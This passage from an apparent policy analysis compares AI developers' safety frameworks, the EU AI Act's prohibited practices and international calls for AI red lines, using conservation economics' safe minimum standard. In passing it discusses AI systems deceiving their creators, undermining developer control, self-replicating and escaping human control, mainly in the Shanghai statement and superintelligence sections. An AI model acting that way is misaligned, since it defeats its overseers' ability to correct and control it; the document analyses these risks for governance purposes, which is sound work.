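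OpenAI did not cite the competitor clause in either announcement. This is some evidence that a threshold can bind a company for weeks, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the delay were a year and a rival were about to overtake it.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's September 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause if those were not ready. The October 2024 version gave the company more freedom to choose tests and safeguards. According to its changelog, Anthropic still maintained its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

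Both versions of Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now describes its old policy as one that applied whatever other developers did, which makes it sound stricter than it was.

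ASL-3, the first of the stricter sets of safeguards, came into use in May 2025. Anthropic found that it could meet this standard alone and at reasonable cost. In the same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer included stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a deployed model than to steal one. The company made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply, though its argument for doing so may well be right.

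On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, partly because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish. Anthropic introduced the safeguards anyway, which is what a safe minimum standard would recommend. But it thought the ambiguity had weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to do the same, and the US government had meanwhile turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

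Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the later requirements alone. The research institute RAND had described the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Ciriacy-Wantrup's assumption that a minimum standard would cost little to maintain had held for ASL-3, but Anthropic expected it to fail at higher levels. Anthropic considered defining those levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea because it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

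Anthropic defends the new version mainly as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk of catastrophe depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. So it has changed its general policy to allow for what rivals might do, whereas OpenAI may use its clause only after confirming what a rival has done.

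The policy now lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that every developer of a model that can automate AI research make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research on security, central logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and at least one external review. It could do all of this and still fall well short of what it recommends for the industry. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

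### Risk Reports and the commitments about competitors

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. For each kind of threat, it has to estimate the risk that remains after mitigation and explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so, why. This is a weighed limit, because a large enough benefit can make almost any risk acceptable.

Anthropic has extra rules for arguments from marginal risk, the risk that its own models add when other companies' models already pose similar dangers. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive and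 the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the report, and so must the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

An outside expert has to review the report only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly, so the board may decide before hearing from them. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

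The only remaining part of the promise to pause is in an appendix about competitors. In that appendix, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To require a strong argument that its safeguards contain catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
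| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it for no more effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

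None of these covers the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. They also don't commit Anthropic to delaying a model that could help design a new pathogen but could not automate AI research. In such cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic confirmed that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit.

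The appendix also reverses the burden of proof, which the conservation rule places on whoever wants to go ahead. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. This evidence will be hard to get because AI companies keep their unreleased models secret. If Anthropic cannot tell how far behind its nearest rival is, it has not committed to delay.

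Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still the latest on Anthropic's website in early December. By then the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic may pause whenever it likes, so its decision is better evidence that it was willing to hold models back than that a binding rule required it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, so the announcement seems to have cost shareholders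 little at first.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta take account of rivals less formally than OpenAI does. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This reservation is broader than OpenAI's because it does not require anyone to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model. Google also considers other companies' models when it judges the remaining risk, so a rival's careless release could make a Google model acceptable in an ordinary assessment.

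Meta builds the comparison into the threshold itself, since its strictest tier covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Suppose Meta's model is the only one that can guide a small group through making a nerve agent. If a competitor then releases a model that can do this equally well, Meta's model is arguably no longer unique and could leave the strictest tier, although its capabilities are unchanged. Meta would not have to call this an exception. A competitor's chatbot does not affect Meta's lower thresholds, because Meta excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison there.

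### Did Anthropic break a promise?

According to GovAI, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote the policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accused the company of abandoning hard commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change, arguing that the company had already reserved the right to revise the policy in earlier versions.

Karnofsky answers the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but his point is less helpful to someone who read the policy in 2023 and wanted to know whether the company would stop if its safeguards were not ready. Readers can't rely on a company to keep a promise when doing so becomes difficult if the company may rewrite the promise first.

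Rewriting a limit is also a greater power than making an exception to it. If OpenAI used its competitor clause, it would have to meet four conditions, and its normal requirements would still apply in other capability areas. Anthropic can change its policy if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose new wording and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Congress used a similar power when it exempted the Tellico Dam after the committee had refused, but Congress did not build the dam.

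Anthropic did make the change openly, before it reached the levels it expected to be too demanding. A company could instead have kept the old wording and concluded for each new model that it had not quite crossed the threshold. Because the tests are ambiguous, outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong. The episode also fits Randall's warning about floors that require too much, though Anthropic acted on a forecast that the requirement would become too demanding.

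### Would a pause achieve anything?

Under the rivals argument, a pause resembles the lottery game, in which people give something up for protection that may not work. Suppose society loses 1 by pausing and 10 in a catastrophe. The total loss from pausing is then 1 if the pause prevents the catastrophe and 11 if rivals cause it anyway. The table adds a third possibility, that the pause lets less careful developers take the lead and doubles the harm.

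| Choice | Loss if rivals cause the harm anyway | Loss if the pause prevents the harm | Loss if the pause doubles the harm | Worst regret without the third possibility | Worst regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 11 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 11 |
| Carry on | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Minimax loss favours carrying on, however little the pause costs and whether or not the third possibility is included. Minimax regret favours pausing if the harm from the catastrophe, L, is more than twice the cost of the pause, C, as it is here. This is the condition from the plant example, and it applies as long as the worst that can happen is that the pause is wasted.

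The answer changes if pausing might raise the total risk by adding harm of B. The largest regret from pausing then becomes B + C, so the rule favours a pause only if L is more than 2C + B. With the figures in the table, this means B must be less than 8. To defeat the case for pausing under minimax regret, Anthropic therefore needs its stronger claim that a pause by a careful developer could make the world less safe, not just the claim that pausing alone would be futile.

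How likely that is makes no difference under either rule. A company that wanted to carry on would only have to describe one way in which pausing might do enormous harm, however far-fetched. Under expected value, it would at least have to defend a probability. If a pause has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the harm and a 10 per cent chance of doubling it, it averts an expected 3 and adds an expected 1. The net reduction of 2 is more than the 1 lost by pausing, so the pause is worthwhile. If the chance of doubling the harm is 25 per cent, the pause adds 2.5, and the net reduction of 0.5 is too small to justify it. Nobody has good evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. The claim that pausing might do enormous harm rests partly on the idea that careful developers at the frontier can make AI turn out well, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,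 complains that Amodei asserts something like this more than he argues for it.

The table also exaggerates how futile a pause is, because it treats the harm from rivals as certain. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9 per cent. If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to about 3.9 per cent, so the pause removes a fifth of the risk without any rival's cooperation. To cancel this benefit, the pause would have to raise each rival's chance from 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent. That could happen if the careful developer's research had been keeping the others safe or if its absence made them hurry, but a company that relies on this argument ought to estimate how large the effect would be.

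Anthropic's commitments about competitors roughly match what minimax loss would recommend, though the company does not argue from that rule. When Anthropic is well ahead, no rival can cause the harm soon, so a pause prevents it for as long as the lead lasts. This resembles the insurance game, in which minimax loss favours protection, and Anthropic promises to delay. When a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic faces the lottery game and does not promise to delay.

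Every developer can reason this way. If each of the five carries on because the other four would, none of them pauses, even if they would all prefer that everyone paused. Anthropic hopes its promise to match careful competitors will help, but the promise applies only once all the competitors with highly capable models are careful. If the others made the same promise, each could be waiting for the rest.

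### How the rivals exception differs from Bishop's

Bishop's exception depends on the social cost of protection, but OpenAI's competitor clause doesn't mention the cost of safeguards. Anthropic weighs benefits and risks to the world, and it counts the loss of its own influence and safety research among the costs of pausing. It does not offer lost revenue as a justification. But Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and the people who estimate the benefit to the world work for the company that would lose revenue by pausing. Hampicke's question of who bears an unacceptable cost is hard to answer when public and private costs are so mixed.

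Bishop left the decision to society's established institutions. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, executives decide, with the board and the Trust involved when marginal risk matters most. The Trust is the closest to an outside check, but it is still part of Anthropic's own governance. People who would suffer in an epidemic have no vote or hearing at either company. An applicant under the ordinary route of the Endangered Species Act must at least make its case in public to officials who do not work for it.

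The main difference is the reason for the exception. Bishop assumed that protection works and asked whether it costs too much. A developer that points to its rivals is arguing that protection may not work, because a rival could cause the same harm. That would be a reason to continue even if pausing cost almost nothing. An oil company making the same argument would tell the committee that poachers would kill the last condors whatever the company did.

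The argument has some force because a safe minimum standard applies to a whole resource. If a fishery needs 600 tonnes of fish to survive the worst years, no single boat can keep the stock above that level while the others go on fishing. Ciriacy-Wantrup's floor was an objective for public policy, so Anthropic has some reason to make its most demanding recommendations for the industry as a whole. But fishing communities agree on a closed season and watch one another. They do not usually let a boat go out during that season just because others might.

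This also affects how long each exception should last. A cost that is too high for one country or company may stay too high until technology improves or somebody shares the expense. The rivals exception is no longer justified once the rivals accept a limit that others can check. Both companies now favour some form of joint restraint. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading developers, and for government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor one another.

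## The AI practices that EU law prohibits, and the exceptions

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI throughout the European Union, mostly for manipulation, surveillance and social control. It also binds foreign companies that sell their systems there. OpenAI and Anthropic can't rewrite these rules the way they can rewrite the limits they set for themselves.

### The ten prohibited practices

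Eight of the bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to add two more bans, both on sexual images. These took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Radel-Cormann (2026) in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

| Prohibited practice | What limits the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Applies only if it distorts their behaviour and significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
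| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same as above |
| Social scoring | Applies only if people suffer for behaviour in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV | No listed exception |
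| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are legal |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data is legal |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Three purposes are legal, with safeguards |
| Making realistic intimate images of identifiable people | Explicit consent makes it legal |
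| Making child sexual abuse material | Defences in national law apply, for example for criminal investigations |

A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. Each member state decides whether to allow fines against its own public authorities, so a police force that breaks the rules on facial recognition may not be fined.

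The new bans treat companies differently depending on what they built. An app designed to undress people in photographs without their consent is illegal outright. A general image generator is illegal only if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to produce such pictures and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Someone who uses the generator breaks the ban only by trying to make such pictures.

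### What counts as significant harm

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the original bans took effect. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the bans, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. The guidelines recommend reading the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

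The bans on manipulation and exploitation depend on whether there is "significant harm", which the Act does not define. The European Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, whether it builds up over time, how many people suffer it, and whether the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable. Irreversible harm will usually be significant. A bruise or brief discomfort usually will not be, but short-lived harms may count if they happen often.

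In one of the guidelines' examples, a wellness chatbot encourages users to exercise hard without resting or drinking water. The chatbot is illegal if the company could have expected some users to follow this advice and have heart attacks, but did not take suitable precautions. This applies even if the company did not intend the harm and no one has been harmed yet.

A regulator therefore has to judge how likely the harm is, although it doesn't need a numerical estimate. Most of the other bans don't require any judgment of likelihood. For example, an employer who uses AI to read workers' moods breaks the law even if no one can show that the workers are likely to be harmed.

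### When police may use live facial recognition

The most detailed exceptions concern "real-time remote biometric identification", which means identifying people from a distance as they pass, usually by comparing their faces with a database. The ban covers police forces, and anyone acting on their behalf, in places open to the public. It does not cover later searches of recorded footage, or shops that scan customers for their own purposes. However, data protection law stopped a Dutch supermarket from using the technology against shoplifters.

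The police may use live identification for three purposes:

1. To search for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
2. To prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
3. To find someone suspected or convicted of a listed crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

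Even these uses are illegal unless the member state has passed a law that permits them. National law may permit fewer purposes but not more.

Suppose a man has kidnapped a girl, and the police have evidence that he will take her out of the city by train that afternoon. They want to use facial recognition cameras at the main station. Before they may use the system, they must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out whom the system will affect, what could go wrong, and how staff will check its results.

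The police then ask a judge, or another independent authority whose decisions are binding, to approve this particular search. The judge considers the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm to the girl if the cameras stay off, and weighs that against the consequences for everyone who walks through the station. The search must also be strictly necessary, so the judge should refuse if officers with photographs could watch the platforms just as well. An approval might cover only that station, the man and the girl, and the hours until the last train.

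In an urgent case, such as when a train leaves in ten minutes, the police may switch the system on before applying for approval, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. They may also wait until afterwards to register the system in an EU database, but they must still complete the impact assessment.

The police may not arrest anyone based on a match alone. If 40,000 people pass through the station and the system wrongly matches one in 10,000, it will raise about four false alarms even if the kidnapper never appears. Two trained people normally have to confirm a match before the police act on it. The police must also report each use to the regulators.

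The European Commission uses the example of a festival to show the limits of the exceptions. The police are not allowed to scan the crowd for anyone with an outstanding arrest warrant, but they may be able to search for a specific drug trafficker if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there.

### National security and research

These safeguards do not apply if an intelligence agency runs the cameras to gather intelligence. Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the operator, so it also covers a private firm working for the agency. If the police use the same cameras to look for a murderer, the Act applies.

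The Court of Justice counts preventing terrorism as part of national security, but it is also one of the purposes for which Article 5 lets the police use live identification. Using live identification to search for a suspect could therefore require a judge's approval under the Act if the search is police work, but not if it is a national-security operation.

This is an easier way around a strict test, like the US exemption for oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico. It is less visible, because no minister has to make a finding and no committee has to vote. But the Court has held that a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security, and that road safety, for example, does not count as national security. A court could therefore check whether the purpose is genuine.

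The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so a company may build a manipulative chatbot in its laboratory to study how people respond. The Seoul commitments go further because they also cover development.

### What justifies the bans

The EU's lawmakers decided that these practices were unacceptable, rather than leaving that decision to companies or regulators. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) calls this a top-down approach to risk. The European Commission reasons much like a deontologist when it says that the practices violate fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature" and conflict with dignity, equality, privacy and democracy.

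Many of the harms are repeated and at least partly reversible. A council that refused someone housing because of a social score can offer them a home and pay compensation. An employer can switch off an emotion detector and delete its records. Others are permanent, such as a suicide that a chatbot encouraged. Intimate images that have been shared can be as hard to recall as a model's published weights, and people can't easily change their faces after a company has added photos of them to a database.

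But even where the harm is irreversible, the bans work differently from a safe minimum standard. Suppose researchers proved that a democracy would survive 500 social scoring systems and collapse at 501. A safe minimum standard might then allow 300, to leave a margin. Article 5 would forbid even the first, because that system would still treat somebody unfairly.

The best argument for seeing the bans as a safe minimum standard is that some of these practices could permanently damage a society's institutions. EU lawmakers worried that live facial recognition would make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from gathering in public. If enough people stopped protesting, opponents of surveillance would lose one of their main ways of ending it. The cameras could still be taken down, but the political freedom needed to order their removal might be gone. Nobody knows how much surveillance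 that would take, so the critical zone has uncertain boundaries. A ban is also the kind of rule Ciriacy-Wantrup preferred when no single number could express the standard.

This argument is persuasive for live facial recognition and for social scoring by governments. It explains much less well why a business with six employees may not monitor their emotions, or why one person may not make an intimate image of another. It also fits poorly with the national-security exclusion, because secret state surveillance is one of the likelier causes of lasting damage to a democracy. Respect for individual rights explains more of the list, although the danger to institutions is another reason for parts of it.

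### Why expense does not open the exceptions

Bishop's exception applies when protection has an unacceptably large social cost of any kind, while the exceptions in Article 5 depend on what the AI would be used for. Suppose shoplifting costs a city's shops €50 million a year, and the police could prevent most of it by spending €1 million on live facial recognition. The city could at least argue under Bishop's rule that going without the cameras costs too much. It can't make that argument to a judge under Article 5, because catching shoplifters is not one of the three purposes, so it would have to persuade the EU to change the law.

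The list of purposes could still be seen as a judgement like Bishop's that lawmakers made in advance. They weighed public security against fundamental rights and decided, in effect, that finding a kidnapped child could justify giving up anonymity in public, but catching a shoplifter could not. Because the list is fixed, the police can't widen the exception by describing the consequences of the ban as extreme. They can still exaggerate a threat, which is one reason to have an independent authority check each request. This check is stricter than anything in the developers' frameworks, where the company that wants to go ahead also decides whether it can.

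A fixed list can also exclude cases in which many people would want an exception. If a lone fraudster is about to flee with the savings of 100,000 pensioners, the police may not use live facial recognition to find him, because fraud is not among the listed crimes. Bishop's wording is vague enough to cover this case, along with many weaker ones.

Cost can still affect what somebody must do to comply. If the only other way to find the kidnapped girl were to post 300 officers across the city, a judge would have to decide whether that was a realistic alternative to the cameras. The company behind an image generator has to install only safeguards that are reasonable for its system, but the European Union explains that they must also match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or make them sufficiently unlikely. It therefore seems that a company may not sell its generator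 without adequate safeguards, even if it finds them too expensive. Cost matters in a similar way under the US Endangered Species Act when biologists look for a "reasonable and prudent alternative".

The 2026 amendment is some evidence that EU lawmakers treat the bans differently from their other rules on AI. They postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" systems, which the Act permits under conditions, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. One reason was that delays in preparing technical standards could significantly raise compliance costs. In the same law, they kept all eight bans and added two. The vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. This evidence is limited, because the original bans had already applied for 17 months and probably cost most companies little.

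### Enforcement so far

National authorities have had the power to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025. In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, none had announced any action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The lack of announced action is weak evidence of whether companies comply, because some may have dropped a banned practice before anyone complained, and some authorities may not have looked for violations. Without cases, the courts have little opportunity to confirm or reject the European Commission's interpretation of the bans.

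Responsibility for enforcing the bans is split among regulators, which probably doesn't help enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum describes an Irish plan to divide the work among several bodies, including the central bank for financial services, a workplace commission for employment and the media regulator for online platforms. The 2026 amendment centralises part of the work by giving the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A case about manipulation by one of the leading chatbots would therefore usually go to the AI Office.

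Older laws restrict some similar practices. For example, a French court applied data protection law to a trial of live facial recognition at two schools and found the trial neither necessary nor proportionate, since the schools could have used badges.

### The EU's counterpart to developer thresholds

A separate part of the AI Act more closely resembles the limits that developers set for themselves. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet this duty. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

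Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter have to set out risk acceptance criteria, which explain how they will decide whether each risk is acceptable. The criteria include the measurable tiers that METR describes. Companies define these tiers mainly by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They also have to leave a safety margin, partly because models can improve after testing.

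A signatory may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it. This rule resembles a safe minimum standard more closely than Article 5 does, because the company has to keep a safety margin when it doesn't know exactly where the danger begins. But the company chooses the risk tiers and decides what is acceptable. The rule doesn't list the expense of a delay as a reason to accept a risk, though that expense could still influence the company's judgement.

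The rules on manipulation show how the two instruments differ. Article 5 prohibits a company from selling a chatbot that manipulates people in ways reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and the company cannot change that limit. The Code lets the same company set its own criteria for how much risk of large-scale manipulation it will accept from the underlying model, but following the Code does not exempt the chatbot from the ban.

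The Code also has less legal force than Article 5. Companies choose whether to sign, and the European Union says codes of this kind have "limited legal effect". Following one does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, though companies may rely on a code that the European Commission has assessed as adequate. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the duty.

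## International calls for AI red lines

A developer outside Europe can ignore the EU's bans if it stays out of the European market. In 2025 three groups of scientists and public figures called for worldwide limits, which only governments can turn into law.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by then, including ten Nobel laureates, as the campaign reported in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Some current signatories, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work for companies that the red lines would restrict. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed as an organisation under its newer name, Z.ai.

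The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* advocates "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026. It gives ten examples, though the organisers think scientists and diplomats should settle the list. Six concern what people may do with AI (uses), and four concern what an AI system can do (behaviours).

The campaign wants any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification methods that auditors can check, and an independent oversight body appointed by the member states. National governments would license advanced systems, require safety audits, and punish violations.

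### The Shanghai statement and the Statement on Superintelligence

Two months before the Global Call, Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai for the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They were mainly worried about deception. According to IDAIS, their statement cites evidence that some AI systems already have the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists three demands from the statement: safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour, and investment in systems that are safe by design. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did an official from a state-affiliated Chinese think tank.

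The Shanghai red lines would cover actions that an AI system must never take. At an earlier meeting in Beijing in 2024, the group proposed banning systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* describes the list as incomplete and promises to add to it.

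The third call is a narrower petition against superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025). The signatories ranged from Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. They want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

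The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires this only for "most" cognitive tasks. A system that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and medicine but was poor at negotiation might be superintelligent under the press release's definition but not the statement's.

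### Release on evidence and release on cost

The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting the prohibition it calls for. The scientific condition concerns the danger itself and would be met once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" because it only required adequate safety measures.

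Suppose scientists think a superintelligent system would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping human control. Suppose also that each year of delay results in a million deaths that the system's medical discoveries would have prevented. If research reduces the chance of escape to one in a billion, scientists may agree that the system is safe, and the prohibition can end if the public also agrees. But if the chance stays at 10 per cent and the deaths from delay rise to ten million a year, the prohibition remains. Under Bishop's exception, the additional deaths could justify going ahead even though the danger had not changed.

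| What changes | Statement on Superintelligence | Bishop's rule | Red line "under any circumstances" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research removes nearly all the danger | Prohibition may end if the public agrees | No exception needed | Depends on the wording of the line |
| The danger stays the same but waiting becomes very costly | Prohibition stays | Exception possible | Prohibition stays |

The wording of a red line affects which systems it covers, because some red lines describe a danger and others describe an activity. A ban on systems that people cannot shut down would stop applying to a system once engineers found a way to shut it down. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would still cover a system that had never made a mistake.

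The condition about public support is different because people might consider the benefits lost by waiting, including the lives superintelligence could save. But both conditions must hold, so public support could not end the prohibition while most scientists still thought the technology dangerous. In a poll the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that position, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution.

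Scientists may find it hard to gather the evidence they need. They can test weaker systems, but a superintelligent one might behave differently, and the prohibition would stop them from building one to find out. The statement also doesn't specify how many scientists must agree to form a broad consensus. If nearly all of them must, the prohibition could last indefinitely.

### Which lines resemble a safe minimum standard

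The campaign's ten examples vary widely in how well they match the first two features of the conservation rule, an irreversible loss and an uncertain threshold.

| Proposed prohibition | Could the loss be irreversible? | Is there an uncertain threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that people cannot shut down after losing control | Yes | Yes |
| Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation | Yes, since nobody may be able to recall the copies | Yes |
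| Systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Sometimes: engineers can restore a power grid, but not lives lost in a blackout | Yes |
| Mass manipulation by AI that is more persuasive than human experts | Possibly, if it damages a country's institutions | Yes |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Possibly, for the same reason | For the damage to institutions |
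| Giving AI authority over nuclear launches | Yes | No, the first case breaks the rule |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Yes, for the people killed | No |
| Child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children | Often, for the child | No |
| AI that pretends to be human | Rarely | No |

The first three fit best, and impersonation fits worst because a company can usually correct it by telling customers they were talking to a machine. It may still be worth banning because people have an interest in not being deceived, but that justification is closer to the one for the EU's bans.

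Even the red lines that fit best lack a clear safety margin. A developer that kept training more capable systems until it built one it could not shut down would discover the limit too late. To follow the conservation rule, it would have to stop while it was still unsure whether it could shut down the next system. The line on weapons of mass destruction is instead too broad, because it covers systems that "facilitate" their development, and even a good chemistry tutor does that to a small extent.

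The campaign handles probabilities better, since none of its ten examples requires anyone to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Licensing would also put the burden of proof on the developer. The red line on manipulation is an exception because it applies only to systems that "demonstrably" persuade people better than human experts can, so an untested system may escape the ban.

Like Ciriacy-Wantrup, the campaign assumes that its limits will cost little. It calls red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree and expects safe innovation to continue. Low cost is plausible for a ban on impersonation, because labelling a chatbot costs almost nothing. It is less clear for a ban on self-improvement, since AI companies want their models to speed up AI research. A strict ban might cost them a great deal, while a loose one might require only a manager's signed authorisation.

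### A rule without Bishop's exception

The campaign's "under any circumstances" is almost the same phrase as Ciriacy-Wantrup's "under all conditions". Neither leaves room for Bishop's exception.

Suppose a natural epidemic is killing 100,000 people a week, and the best AI model for designing vaccines could also help novices make a biological weapon. Under Bishop's rule, a government could argue that keeping the model from the public would lead to too many deaths, whereas the campaign's line would prohibit anyone from deploying the model while it can help people make weapons. The government might avoid the conflict by restricting access to fifty vetted laboratories, which would count as mitigation if the restrictions worked. An absolute line is much easier to defend when such alternatives exist.

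The campaign also cites precedents that are weaker than its own definition of a red line. It presents the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as early versions, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model, and Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause.

### Can states agree on a line and check it?

Critics can object that the proposed lines are too vague to enforce. The campaign replies that experts at all of its workshops independently raised the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and autonomous weapons. However, agreeing on what to ban within each area is much harder.

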